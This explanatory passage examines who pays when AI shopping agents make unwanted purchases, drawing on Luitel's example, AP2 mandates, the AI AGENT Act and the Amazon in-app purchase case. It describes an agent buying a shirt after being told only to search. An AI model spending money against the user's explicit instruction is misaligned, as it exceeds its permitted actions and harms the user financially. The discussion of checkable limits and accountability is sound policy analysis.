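Better records, such as AP2's signed mandates, may not be enough, as the researcher Aashis Luitel explains in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). In Luitel's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of a valid order, the payment service has a record of a valid charge, and the AI company has the instruction not to buy. All these records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge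 to the task the user gave.

The shop accepted the order because the agent had an access token that allowed purchases. The user might have approved that token weeks earlier for a different task. The AI company had the new instruction not to buy, but neither the shop nor the payment service could see it.

Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the limits might let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or pass on the right to buy. The user would approve the limits before the agent started, and software would check them before every action. Signed records would link the account, the agent and the task to whatever followed.

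With AP2, an earlier open mandate for shirts at up to $30 would allow the purchase and then count as evidence against the user. A record of her instruction not to buy would help her show what she wanted, but it would still be a legal question whether the shop, the AI company or nobody owed her the money.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated a task. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require one chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

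### How earlier disputes ended

Few unwanted purchases by agents have become public, and those that have, such as Operator's purchase of eggs, didn't establish a rule about who pays. The family in Texas reportedly gave the dollhouse to a hospital. Most people who receive an unwanted $24 parcel probably return or keep it, so the lack of published disputes doesn't mean mistakes are rare.

Digital Transactions (2026) compares the situation with earlier disputes over Zelle, a US service for sending money between bank accounts, and over frauds in which criminals persuade people to make a payment themselves. Banks long treated such payments as authorised because the customer had sent them. Public pressure changed some of those assumptions, but regulators stepped in only after losses had grown. British banks now have to reimburse many of the victims.

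An older case about children's purchases may be a closer match. Parents had linked their cards to Amazon accounts and handed tablets to their children, who bought things inside games. The US Federal Trade Commission sued, and in 2016 a federal judge found that Amazon had unfairly billed the parents without their informed consent. The next year Amazon agreed to offer refunds, and more than $70 million in charges were potentially eligible.

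The parents had given Amazon a card and their children the device, much as Ruth gives her agent a wallet and a browser. The judge asked whether the account holder had agreed to the particular charges, rather than whether she had let somebody use the account. That ruling concerned a seller that designed its own checkout, so it wouldn't make Ruth's bank or an honest roaster pay for the grinder. It would be more useful against a company that supplied both the agent and the checkout and let the agent spend through that checkout without asking her.
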